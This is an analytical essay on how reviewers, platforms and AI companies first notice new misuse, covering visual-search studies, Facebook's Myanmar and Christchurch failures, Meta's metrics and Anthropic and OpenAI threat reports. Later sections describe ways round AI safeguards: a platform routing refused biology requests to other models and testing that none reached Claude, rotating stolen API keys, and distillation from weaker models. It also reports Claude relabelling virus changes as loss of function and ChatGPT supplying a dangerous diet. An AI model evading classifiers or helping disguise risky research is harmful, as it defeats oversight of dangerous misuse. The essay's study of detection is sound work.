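People often miss things they are looking for when those things are rare, a related problem that psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites several experiments, including one by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in which untrained people sometimes missed 40%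 of targets or more when at most 10% of trials had one.

The scam in the model would be rare by these standards, since it makes up 0.5% of the flags. That is close to the rate in breast cancer screening, where radiologists find three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a hospital's screening service, spreading them over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in the ordinary work, a much higher percentage than in the single session. This is better evidence than the laboratory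 tasks because the readers were specialists doing their normal job, and the comparison used the same images.

People may miss rare targets because they stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that in more than a third of missed cancers, the radiologist never looked directly at the area around the cancer. People may also miss rare targets because their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

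Both explanations may well apply to chats. A reviewer who has opened 80 harmless conversations that day may skim the next one and close it before reaching the passage that matters, which could be on the fortieth page of a long conversation. Like a mammogram, a conversation stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, so the reviewer risks stopping too early. These experiments are therefore a fair guide to how often reviewers miss a rare kind of violation that they already know.

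These studies are weaker evidence about new misuse, because the people in them knew what they were looking for, while reviewers haven't been shown an example of a new scam in advance. If radiologists miss 30% of cancers, they still find 70%, far more than the 20% assumed in the model for a new scam.

A closer parallel is *How did I miss that?*, a study of how radiologists overlook things they were not mainly searching for. People looked for some specific objects and, at the same time, for anything in certain broad categories. When both kinds of target were equally common, people missed 9% of the specific ones and 23% of those defined only by category. When category targets made up a fifth of all targets, people missed 37.5% of them and only 5% of the specific ones. The difference disappeared only when category targets were four times as common as specific ones.

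A reviewer has a similar double task, because the usage policy describes some violations quite precisely, while new misuse is at best a vague extra category. The experiment had only 12 participants, and they at least knew the categories. Reviewers who have no category for a new scam would probably miss more than 37.5% of it. But some new patterns are hard to overlook in text. A chatbot that tells a user he has been chosen to save the universe stands out more than a letter T among many Ls, which is a typical laboratory task.

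A reviewer who finds the violation a conversation was flagged for might stop reading and miss a second problem. *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* gives some reason for optimism. Its participants found targets defined by category harder to spot, but finding one target did not make them worse at finding another. Reviewers may differ, because they can often decide a case after finding one violation and then have no reason to read on.

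In the model, with 50 new flags a day, reviewers are ahead of the flag count if they recognise more than about one in 18 of the instances they read. If the company waits for three sightings, they have to recognise about one in six, which is only slightly below the invented recognition rate of 20%.

The experiments suggest that companies will find it hard to improve recognition. *Individual differences* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including forcing them to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also made them raise more false alarms. A company could do this by adding a batch of scams to the queue each week, but reviewers would be practising on scams the company already knew about.

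*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases to the normal workload did no better than having two people screen each case. For early warning, though, it would be better for two reviewers to read different conversations, unless the company also needs double reading to avoid wrongful bans. Suppose each reviewer recognises the scam 20% of the time. If two reviewers read each conversation separately, at least one of them recognises it 36% of the time, but the same staff get through only half as many conversations, so the average wait rises from 10 days to about 11.

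Rewards look more promising. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewarding people for rare targets reduced the low-prevalence effect, although how often a target appeared mattered more than the reward. This fits the game in which Attenberg and colleagues paid people to find a classifier's mistakes. For new misuse, it is hard to decide what to reward. A bonus for every note about something new would give reviewers a reason to fill the log with trivial notes.

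Speed quotas could leave reviewers too little time to recognise a new pattern. *The dark happenings behind the scenes of ChatGPT* (Bakar, 2025) repeats TIME's reporting on the Kenyan workers who labelled text to make ChatGPT less toxic. The workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages a shift, while their employer put the number at 70. In eight hours of reading, a worker would have less than two minutes per passage at 250 passages and almost seven at 70. The workers also earned commission for speed and accuracy. They labelled text for training and did not review live conversations, so their quotas don't show how fast today's reviewers work.

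A quota that makes reviewers read twice as many conversations can help them find a new pattern sooner, as long as their chance of recognising it in each conversation falls by less than half. A quick look may be enough to spot a scam that shows in the first line, but doubling the pace could leave reviewers almost no chance of recognising a delusion that grows over hundreds of messages.

Reviewers can also recognise something new and leave no record of it. If the form offers only "fraud", "harassment", "other violation" and "no violation", a reviewer who finds an unfamiliar scam will probably choose "fraud". A box for "something new" would help, because it is quick to tick and reminds reviewers that unfamiliar cases are worth reporting. But "something new" is still a vague target, and the experiments suggest that people miss vague targets more often than specific ones.

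False alarms can also cause alert fatigue, in which people who have dealt with many of them begin to take the next one less seriously. A tired reviewer may read the strange passage and dismiss it rather than overlook it. In the earlier hate speech example, about 98% of the web pages that the classifier labelled hateful would be harmless, so a reviewer who has closed 49 harmless cases in a row has good reason to expect that the next one is harmless too.

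AI companies sometimes accept many false alarms to avoid missing dangerous requests. Mishcon de Reya tested Fable's cybersecurity safeguards and found that ordinary work by legitimate security professionals triggered them. If the same safeguards fed a review queue, reviewers would see a lot of routine security work. They might then mistake a new attack technique for routine work, especially if they could not read the code.

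Many reviewers lack the specialist knowledge to judge what they read. In one reply that the Center for Countering Digital Hate collected, ChatGPT offered a five-day version of a diet of about 500 calories a day, warned that the diet was unsafe without medical supervision, and then suggested a healthier plan. A reviewer might see the warning and conclude that ChatGPT had behaved responsibly, but a doctor who treats eating disorders would be more likely to notice that it had given the dangerous plan anyway.

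In 2025 OpenAI said it was working with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress. But advising on the model's replies is different from reading flagged chats, and specialists who don't read those chats can't notice what is new in them.

Experts can also fail to recognise a new pattern. The Pulitzer Center investigation describes Jim, a British sign-maker who came to believe in spring 2025 that xAI's chatbot Grok was alive. His family took him to several hospitals, which sent him home, and in April he was detained in a psychiatric facility. His doctors didn't immediately realise that the chatbot was triggering his symptoms, and let him keep using his devices. They now believe that his long use of the chatbot caused a psychotic episode, but nobody made the connection for months. Jim made it himself after he read about Etienne Brisson,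 a Canadian who was setting up a support group and already knew of hundreds of similar cases.

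## Who noticed first on social media platforms

Social media companies had review queues long before ChatGPT existed, and some of their failures are well documented. For each failure, it helps to ask who noticed the problem first, how they told the company, how long the company took to act, and what its metrics showed in the meantime. Company statements, leaked documents and outside investigations provide a detailed record of Facebook, whose parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021.

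### Hate speech in Myanmar

Activists in Myanmar say they started warning Facebook in 2012. The Myanmar Internet Project reports that many people died in communal violence in 2012 and 2013, and that rumours on Facebook, often invented, set off several of the outbreaks.

Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) describes the warnings that followed. In November 2013 Aela Callan, an Australian filmmaker studying at Stanford, met a Facebook vice president. He put her in touch with two officials and a project to bring the internet to poor countries, but she said he did not connect her with anyone "who could deal with the actual problem". In 2014 Matt Schissler, a researcher, gave Facebook officials specific examples in a series of calls. One was a page whose title announced a genocide of Muslims. Facebook removed the page. That July, two men died in riots in Mandalay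 after a false rumour of a rape spread online. Myanmar's government briefly blocked Facebook and later began to report posts to it. In 2015 Schissler and David Madden, a technology entrepreneur, each gave a talk at Facebook's headquarters.

In *Update on Myanmar* (Su, 2018), Facebook admitted that it had been "too slow" and said it had set up a dedicated team for Myanmar early in 2018, four years after Callan's meeting. By then, some 700,000 Rohingya, members of a mostly Muslim minority, had fled the country. Reuters started from a disaster and looked for earlier warnings, so its account can't show how many similar warnings about other countries were not followed by a disaster. But many people warned Facebook about Myanmar, and they knew the country and brought examples, so the company had good reason to look into the warnings in 2014.

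Facebook had very few people who could have noticed the problem themselves. It had one reviewer who spoke Burmese in 2014 and about four in 2015, when it had 7.3 million active users in Myanmar. Reviewers in Manila who received Burmese posts spoke English, and one told Reuters that they would answer "I don't know the language" and leave the matter to Facebook.

Even a report that reached a reviewer could fail because of how the user had filed it. An activist reported a photo of an aid worker in a post that called him a traitor to the nation. Facebook replied that the photo did not break its rules, though anyone who read the whole post could have seen the danger. Activists complained for six weeks before an employee explained that they had reported the photo and not the comment above it.

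The metrics gave little warning. Su wrote that few people reported content in Burmese, partly because of problems with the reporting tools. More than 90% of phones in Myanmar used a font that did not display standard Burmese text properly, so many people couldn't read Facebook's instructions. An analyst who ranked countries by user reports could have concluded that Myanmar had little harmful content.

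Facebook's software did not make up for the missing reports. In the last quarter of 2017, just after the violence peaked, Facebook found only 13% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before a user reported it. The share rose to 52% by the second quarter of 2018 and 63% by the third, according to Facebook (2018). Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in an interview that the company's systems had detected inflammatory messages in September 2017. Six Myanmar groups replied, "We believe your system, in this case, was us," and Zuckerberg apologised.

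Facebook's rules already prohibited dehumanising speech, so most of this was not strictly novel misuse. The company lacked people who could read the posts. The false rumours were closer to a new category. In 2018, four years after the Mandalay riots, Facebook changed its rules to remove misinformation that could contribute to imminent violence.

User reports may still achieve little. For Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), researchers collected 232 hateful Facebook posts. A month later, 132 had disappeared, and the researchers reported the other 100 from ordinary accounts. Facebook accepted three of the reports, rejected 89 and never answered eight. Most of the rejections came after exactly 96 or 120 hours, so Human Rights Myanmar suspects that software may have closed those reports when a deadline passed. This was a hard test, because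 the posts had already survived a month. But if the suspicion is right, many of the reports were never read by a reviewer, and more accurate reporting would not have helped.

### The Christchurch livestream

On 15 March 2019 a man attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the shootings live on Facebook for 17 minutes. Fewer than 200 people watched the live broadcast and none of them reported it, according to Sonderby (2019), in *Update on New Zealand*. The first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police. By then about 4,000 people had viewed it.

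Faster reviewers could not have stopped the live broadcast of the New Zealand terrorist attack, because nothing had put the video in Facebook's review queue. Once someone reported it, the queue's rules slowed its review. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* explains that Facebook gave priority to reports about videos that were still live, but to reports about recently live videos only when the user reported a suicide. The users who reported the attack video chose other reasons, so their reports went through the ordinary procedure. Facebook had designed this exception for a kind of emergency it already knew about, and after the attack it considered adding more categories.

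Facebook's software did not flag the video either. Rosen wrote that the company would need many examples of such footage to train a classifier, but had few. Facebook also feared that a more sensitive classifier would flag thousands of livestreamed video games, causing reviewers to miss real attacks.

Once people had identified the original, software became very useful for catching copies. Facebook made a digital fingerprint of the video and in the first 24 hours blocked 1.2 million copies at upload. It removed another 300,000 after users had posted them. Software therefore stopped 80% of the copies that Facebook caught, but that figure doesn't reflect its failure to detect the original.

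The case also suggests that an audience may not protect a platform. At least one user of the forum 8chan captured the video and posted a link to a copy before anyone alerted Facebook. People who follow such a link may include those least likely to report what they see.

### Meta's channel for outside experts

Meta also takes reports from organisations that know a region or a community well. In February 2023 its Trusted Partner programme had 465 of them in 122 countries, from small local groups to international human rights organisations. One partner said it now reported "accounts and trends or campaigns that we see picking up" as well as single posts, according to *Safety at Stake* (2023), a review by Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media.

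Meta told Internews that it does not use automation to assess partners' reports, which go straight to a team that works around the clock. The team deals first with anything that might cause imminent harm. It brings in a native speaker if necessary, and may ask the people who write Meta's rules about a case the rules do not clearly cover. It can also alert other teams to a worrying trend. Meta expected most reports to take one to five days.

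Partners described a much less reliable service. Internews waited 232 days for an answer about posts inciting violence against LGBT people. After Russia invaded in 2022, partners in Ukraine usually heard back within 72 hours, while partners in Ethiopia waited weeks or months during the Tigray war. One partner warned Meta about posts that falsely linked a man to the Islamic State. Meta answered that the posts broke no rules. It removed them only after he was murdered and the partner sent a news article about it.

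Outside Ukraine, the partners with the best experiences bypassed the channel and messaged someone they knew at Meta on Signal or WhatsApp. Some got the original decision reversed that way, but an organisation with equally good evidence and no contact at Meta had to wait.

Internews heard from only 24 partners, about 5% of the total. It chose them from organisations it already knew because Meta declined to tell the others about the review. Internews was itself a dissatisfied partner. Meta objected that the sample was too small to give an accurate picture, but refused to share its response times.

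Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* (2025) gives a median response time of 1.02 days for the second quarter of 2022. Internews sent the report that took 232 days in that same quarter. Both figures can be right, because a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases take. Meta resolved 69% of cases within five days that quarter and 81% in the second quarter of 2024, although partners were by then reporting four times as many items.

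The slow cases matter most for early warning. Reviewers can quickly decide on a threat that clearly breaks a rule, but a harm that no rule describes needs specialists and perhaps a new rule. Reports of new kinds of harm are therefore probably overrepresented among the 19% of cases that still took more than five days in 2024.

Meta's figures also show that partners' reports reached the people who write its rules more often over time. Just over 40 reported items did so in the second quarter of 2022, or about one in 300, compared with more than 600 two years later, or about one in 80. Meta takes this as evidence that partners find "novel harms". Some of the 600 were probably ordinary borderline cases, since staff also consult the rule writers when they are unsure whether a post puts someone in danger. Still, few published figures show so directly that outsiders' observations reach people who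 can change a policy.

Expert partners can also report harmful posts late. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a video of people trying to break into a police cell in Haiti to reach a suspected gang member, with a call for a lynching. A partner reported it 11 days later, and Meta took another eight days to remove it. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, concluded that after such a delay Meta should have left the video up as news.

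### Why reviewers are missing from these accounts

In these accounts, activists, researchers, officials, police and ordinary users raised the alarm. None of the accounts credits a reviewer with the first warning.

Reviewers may have given warnings that the public never heard. Facebook had outsourced much of its review of Asian content to the consulting firm Accenture, under the code name Project Honey Badger. Reviewers there typically had one-year renewable contracts and agreed not to reveal that they worked for Facebook. Accenture told Reuters that confidentiality mainly protected its staff and clients. A reviewer who had warned a supervisor about Myanmar in 2016 would have risked losing their contract renewal by telling a journalist.

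More than half a dozen former reviewers of Southeast Asian content talked to Reuters, and they described fast work, inconsistent rules and an enormous queue. If one of them had given a warning that was ignored, they would have had an obvious reason to mention it. Facebook's silence is harder to interpret, because the company would benefit from crediting its staff with an early discovery unless it had failed to act on it.

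Reviewers' working conditions are better evidence of whether they missed early signs of misuse than the lack of public accounts from them. Former reviewers said that they often had to judge 1,000 or more items a day, which leaves at most 29 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. They worked through posts that were mostly reported by users and did not search for hate speech themselves. Facebook had also trained them to leave a post up when in doubt. Facebook replied that it set no quota and encouraged reviewers to take the time they needed. In Myanmar before 2015, reviewers probably did miss the pattern, because one Burmese speaker could not have read enough posts to see it. For languages with thousands of reviewers, confidentiality could well be hiding some early warnings.

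Reviewers can also help reveal new kinds of abuse without realising that they are new. At Meta, when the rules don't tell a reviewer how to decide a case, operations teams often take it to the policy team, whose answer can become a rule for later cases. The reviewer only has to notice that they are unsure, which is easier than recognising a new pattern of abuse.

This works only if reviewers are allowed to say they are unsure and someone tracks those answers. The Manila reviewers who answered that they did not know the language were in effect reporting a gap. If Facebook had counted those answers by country, it might have seen that it could not enforce its rules in Myanmar.

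### What the platforms' metrics leave out

Facebook's 13% for Myanmar is a proactive rate. Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) defines this as the number of items Meta found and acted on before a user reported them, divided by all the items it acted on. A post that nobody finds is missing from both numbers. Suppose people post 1,000 hateful messages. Software finds 48, users report two more, and the company removes all 50. Its proactive rate is 96%, although 950 hateful messages are still online.

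*Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) reported in October 2021 that Facebook had found over 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it. But CNN (2021) reported that a leaked internal document put the share of all hate speech that Facebook removed at as little as 3% to 5%. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) contrasted an internal estimate of less than 5% with Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress that the company removed 94% of the hate speech it found. Both figures could be true because Zuckerberg's covered only the hate speech that Facebook found, but few listeners would have guessed how little that was.

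News organisations described the internal estimate differently. The Hans India, summarising a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the 3% to 5% was a share of views of hateful posts, and covered only posts that automated systems removed. On that reading, the estimate leaves out posts that people removed after complaints. Rosen objected that Facebook also shows doubtful posts to fewer people without removing them, which neither figure counts, but agreed that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

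A company can even raise its proactive rate by listening less to its users. According to The Hans India's summary of the Wall Street Journal article, Facebook had reduced the time reviewers spent on hate speech complaints and made other changes that led to fewer complaints. This helped make the software look more successful than it was. In the example with 50 removals, the rate would rise from 96% to 100% if the company ignored both user reports. This is the wrong incentive for early warning, because users may report things the software cannot recognise.

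The rate can also fall when software improves. The rate for hate speech dropped from 95.6% to 90.2% in the third quarter of 2022, and Meta's *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022* (2022) attributes the drop to greater accuracy. If software removes 95 posts and user reports lead to five more removals, the rate is 95%. If the software then stops making 50 mistaken removals, it accounts for 45 of the remaining 50 removals, and the rate falls to 90%.

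Facebook preferred to be judged on prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. Facebook (2019) compared it to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. To estimate prevalence, Facebook samples the content people see, and reviewers label what breaks the rules. Unlike the proactive rate, prevalence includes posts that nobody reported and no software found. In October 2021 hate speech made up about 0.05% of views, roughly half the share of three quarters earlier.

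A global average can hide a severe problem in one country. In 2018 Facebook had 18 million active users in Myanmar out of 2.2 billion worldwide, or about 0.8%. If they also accounted for 0.8% of all views, a tenfold rise in hate speech there, from 0.05% of views to 0.5%, would have raised the worldwide figure from 0.050% to about 0.054%. Facebook could still have published that as about 0.05%. It could have calculated a separate figure for Myanmar, but only with enough Burmese speakers to label the sample.

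Measuring prevalence is also a poor way to find dangerous content that few people see. The original Christchurch video had about 4,000 views, so a sample of one view in a million would almost certainly have missed it.

Measured prevalence also depends on the people who label the sample. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to better training for reviewers and changes to how they worked. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gives the same explanation for an earlier rise in violent content on Facebook. The labellers had presumably missed some violations before they learned to recognise them.

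Prevalence does respond to some real changes. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes a rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook in the first half of 2026, from 0.15–0.16% of views to 0.20–0.21%, to "real world events". But violent images are a familiar category, and Meta would have learned about those events much sooner from the news.

Outsiders again disagreed with Meta's metrics after January 2025, when Meta decided to search less actively for minor violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company would rely more on user reports to find these violations. Facebook's removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025, according to figures that Human Rights Myanmar compiled from Meta's reports.

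The Center for Countering Digital Hate then studied nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives in the six months before and after the change. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that threats of violence increased fourfold and abusive comments tripled. Meta answered that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025", according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026).

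Both could be right, because comments to 100 politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook, and a threat of violence does not have to be hateful conduct in Meta's sense. The campaign group used language models to sort the comments, with about 79% accuracy, so its counts are rough. But if the models made the same mistakes before and after the change, those mistakes alone would not produce a fourfold increase. The study is stronger evidence that these 100 politicians received more threats than Meta's average is evidence that they didn't.

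Simple counts can make one event look like many new cases. According to *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026), a single viral meme caused the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children's first day with a million reports, in 2023. The centre coped because software could group the copies. Literature the paper cites raises the concern that AI could produce as many images that are all different, which would be much harder to group.

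### What is different about chatbots

Activists in Myanmar could read the Facebook pages that worried them, and Human Rights Myanmar could search for hateful posts and track what happened to them. Nobody outside an AI company can read or search other people's private chats with its models. Someone who gets help with a scam has no reason to report it, and the intended victim sees only the finished message.

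Outsiders can still notice a model's output when it leaves the chat. People who saw the sexualised images that users made with Grok could complain about them, but people who receive fraudulent emails can rarely tell which model wrote them, or whether one did. Users can also share their own conversations, as Allan Brooks did. An AI company could offer support groups, banks and fraud helplines something like Meta's Trusted Partner channel. These organisations would mostly hear from people who had already been harmed, so their reports would come late for those people but might still reveal a pattern of misuse early.

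A proactive rate would mean even less for a chatbot than for Facebook. Almost nobody can report a private chat, so software will find nearly all the misuse that the company acts on. The rate would be close to 100% whether the software caught most of the misuse or hardly any.

Prevalence carries over better to AI models, because a company can draw a random sample of conversations and have people or software label them. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania is a similar measure, based on users instead of views. Like Facebook's figure, it can hide a sharp rise in one language or small group of users. Human labelling would also intrude more on privacy than it does on Facebook, where others have already seen the posts.

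AI companies also have an advantage over social media platforms. A Facebook reviewer usually sees a post after it is published, while a chatbot company may have a fraudster's instructions, first draft and corrections before any victim receives the email. A reviewer who reads that conversation can learn what the fraudster is trying to do and perhaps stop it. But if the reviewer misses the fraud, nobody else except the fraudster may ever see the conversation, whereas in Myanmar activists kept sending Facebook the posts that its reviewers had missed.

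## Who noticed first when AI models were misused

Anthropic and OpenAI publish threat reports about people their investigators caught misusing the companies' models. These reports are the best public evidence of how AI companies first notice misuse, although they often leave this out.

The largest report is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It contains 43 cases in seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and illicit distillation, in which another company secretly trains its model on Claude's answers.

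In 29 of the 43 cases, Anthropic doesn't say how it found the activity. In nine more, it credits its own investigations but doesn't say what prompted them. Two cases came from "internal detections", which presumably means software. Only three cases have a clear first signal: two tips from outsiders and one request that a classifier blocked.

OpenAI discloses even less. It does not clearly say what first alerted it to the misuse in any of the seven case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), or to the two Chinese influence campaigns in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) credits a lead from Meta for one case.

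The table covers eight cases. It favours those with a known first signal, so it makes the reports look more informative than they are.

| Case | Company | First signal | How long it ran | Changes besides bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on the chikungunya virus | Anthropic | Classifier blocked a request | Not stated | Findings used in new safeguards |
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Tip from a research group | Not stated | Automated detection of similar behaviour |
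| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Anthropic | Tip from OpenAI | Not stated | Detection of similar behaviour |
| Fake local news sites | Anthropic | Not stated | Mid-2025 to December 2025 or later | New detection methods |
| Software for a Russian drone swarm | Anthropic | Not stated | Mid-May 2026 to August at the latest | Findings used in safeguards |
| Hacking with a stolen key | Anthropic | Not stated | About three weeks on one key | Measures against the same hackers |
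| Articles on African politics | OpenAI | Lead from Meta | Not stated | Not stated |
| Fake think tank | OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) | AI-generated social media posts | Not stated | Not stated |

Even in this favourable selection, 10 of the 24 entries are "not stated". The companies may have good reasons for leaving this out, since a precise account of how they caught someone would help the next person avoid detection. But outsiders therefore can't calculate a lead time for any of these cases, especially as the companies never say when a metric would have flagged the misuse.

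The reports also contain very little about ordinary reviewers. Enforcement staff are one of the four sources of leads for Anthropic's investigators, but they are not explicitly credited in any of the 43 cases. Yet a reviewer's remark could have started any of the 29 unexplained cases, or any of the nine that Anthropic attributes to its own investigations. Somebody also reviewed the blocked request before that investigation began, so reviewers may have played an important part in anywhere from one to 39 cases.

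The choice of cases adds to the uncertainty. Anthropic describes them as its most notable and novel cases, not as typical misuse. They also can't include operations that nobody noticed, so they don't show how often each kind of signal fails.

### A blocked request that led to a larger discovery

The chikungunya case is the closest either company comes to describing an early warning from a review queue. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affected how it spreads and evades the immune system. Such research can help with vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous.

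The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request, but Anthropic still investigated further. An initial review had found that the researchers appeared to be civilians while the work was to take place at a military research institute, and that combination worried the company.

The investigators discovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. It hid the scientists' location and normally used a service that kept no record of the content. The platform's developers knew that Anthropic's classifiers annoyed their customers, so they built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

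One blocked request would hardly have changed a daily flag count, so this case is good evidence that reading a single flagged item can reveal something a metric would not. The discovery was partly luck, though, because the request would normally have gone through the platform's hidden channel. The classifier was also designed to detect exactly this kind of virus research, but the platform behind the request was new. Anthropic doesn't say who did the initial review, and it may have been a biologist rather than an ordinary reviewer.

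Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The developers then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if a forbidden question still reached Claude. If this worked, the classifier would have had less to block, and the flag count would have fallen even though the research continued. Claude also helped edit some of the results, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function rather than a gain.

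Two other cases suggest that strict safeguards on one model can shift misuse to another. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all on Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic thinks the help was mainly clerical. The Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and another US company's model, which it considered less well protected. In both cases, anyone who watched only the flags on the best-protected model might have concluded that the misuse had stopped.

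Sometimes the content of a conversation gives little reason for a flag. Two researchers used Claude to design or redesign toxins, mostly for medical purposes. A classifier meant to stop novices from making known weapons let nearly all of this through, as intended. Anthropic banned the researchers' accounts for using Claude from unsupported countries. In a separate search, it reviewed 30 days of activity that it associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, mostly ordinary civilian science. A search like this starts with who the users are, which a reviewer reading one conversation may be unable to tell.

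### Tips from outside and posts in public

Outsiders who gave tips had usually seen something the AI company could not. For example, the research group All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner, had reported that Wagner created a radio station in the Central African Republic. The group's tip led Anthropic to an account that used Claude to write the station's pro-Russian stories, and its work independently confirmed who was involved. Most of the stories looked like the work of a local journalist, so a reviewer without this background could easily have taken them for ordinary news.

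Claude did refuse one of this user's requests, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. A reviewer who saw that refusal would have had good reason to look at the rest of the account. But Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone did, or whether the refusal came before the tip.

OpenAI's tip about Kenya concerned people who had returned to ChatGPT after earlier enforcement. Anthropic then found an account that asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets, many of them praising a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The user wanted the tweets to look like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary Kenyans. The same user requested posts for shops in the same way, so a reviewer might well have thought the account belonged to a marketing agency.

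Meta gave OpenAI a lead about a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, who wrote about African politics. Some of the texts appeared on Facebook pages that posed as news outlets in Kenya, Ghana and other countries. Facebook showed that people in Russia and Ukraine managed some of these pages, so the deception was much easier to recognise on Facebook than in ChatGPT.

The fake local news sites also left public evidence of coordination. On 11 September 2025, several of them published almost identical articles about Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes. Anthropic traced about 70 such sites to a French advertising agency, whose account used Claude to write and rewrite the articles. No single conversation with Claude would have shown that supposedly independent newspapers were coordinating to publish the same story.

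Anthropic says it stopped this operation early, before it could build a real audience. By then the sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic's report covers only activity that it stopped from December onwards, so if it noticed the matching articles on the day they appeared, it took at least 81 days to close the account. Although the operation had not yet built a real audience, it was no longer at an early stage in its use of Claude.

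OpenAI's investigation of a fake think tank, published in August 2026, began with AI-generated social media posts. OpenAI doesn't explain whether its investigators first found the posts on social media or noticed ChatGPT writing them. The posts promoted the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be based in Israel and published an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The people who wrote the posts were very likely in Russia and told ChatGPT to remove any hints of this from their English.

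ChatGPT had written none of the articles on the institute's website. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some of it under the wrong author's name. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. OpenAI's own data covered only the advertising for a much larger deception, so investigators had to follow the links to find the rest.

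Outsiders had plenty of time to notice the institute, because its website dated from February 2025, 18 months before OpenAI's report. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* adds that the site listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it. Any of them could have found it by searching for their own name. As far as OpenAI knows, nobody had reported the campaign before. This is a counterexample to the cases from Facebook, because OpenAI seems to have noticed the campaign before the public did.

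Investigators can also become targets. A scam network that was probably based in Cambodia used ChatGPT to write text messages and sent them in bulk to American phone numbers. One message reached an investigator at OpenAI. The investigator received WhatsApp messages showing a lively conversation among a group of investors. The scammers had invented the investors and translated the entire conversation from Chinese all at once. OpenAI doesn't say whether the text message started the investigation. Even if it did, companies can't rely on scammers contacting their staff as a way to detect misuse.

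### Misuse that continued for weeks

Some of the misuse the companies describe went on for weeks. Hackers whom Anthropic links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private, broke into companies and took their API keys. An API key is a code that lets software use an AI model on a customer's account, and the customer is charged for that use. The hackers used one stolen key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, continued attacking a non-profit and looked for weaknesses in a third organisation's systems.

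A stolen key makes misuse harder to notice because the company sees the activity under a legitimate customer's name. A reviewer might assume the customer was testing its own security. The customer could notice an unusually large bill, but perhaps only at the end of the month. Another hacker attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys, and switched between keys so that the traffic blended in with the real owners' traffic.

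Three weeks is a very long time for such an attack. In one case, hackers from the same group went from a single stolen access code to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A reviewer who noticed the misuse on the second day would have been too late to protect that victim, but might have been in time to protect later ones.

Even a model's refusal doesn't always end misuse quickly. In mid-October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, so the account was still open about two weeks after the refusal. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI had looked at it yet, or perhaps investigators wanted to learn more. The user's reports did describe hundreds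 of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

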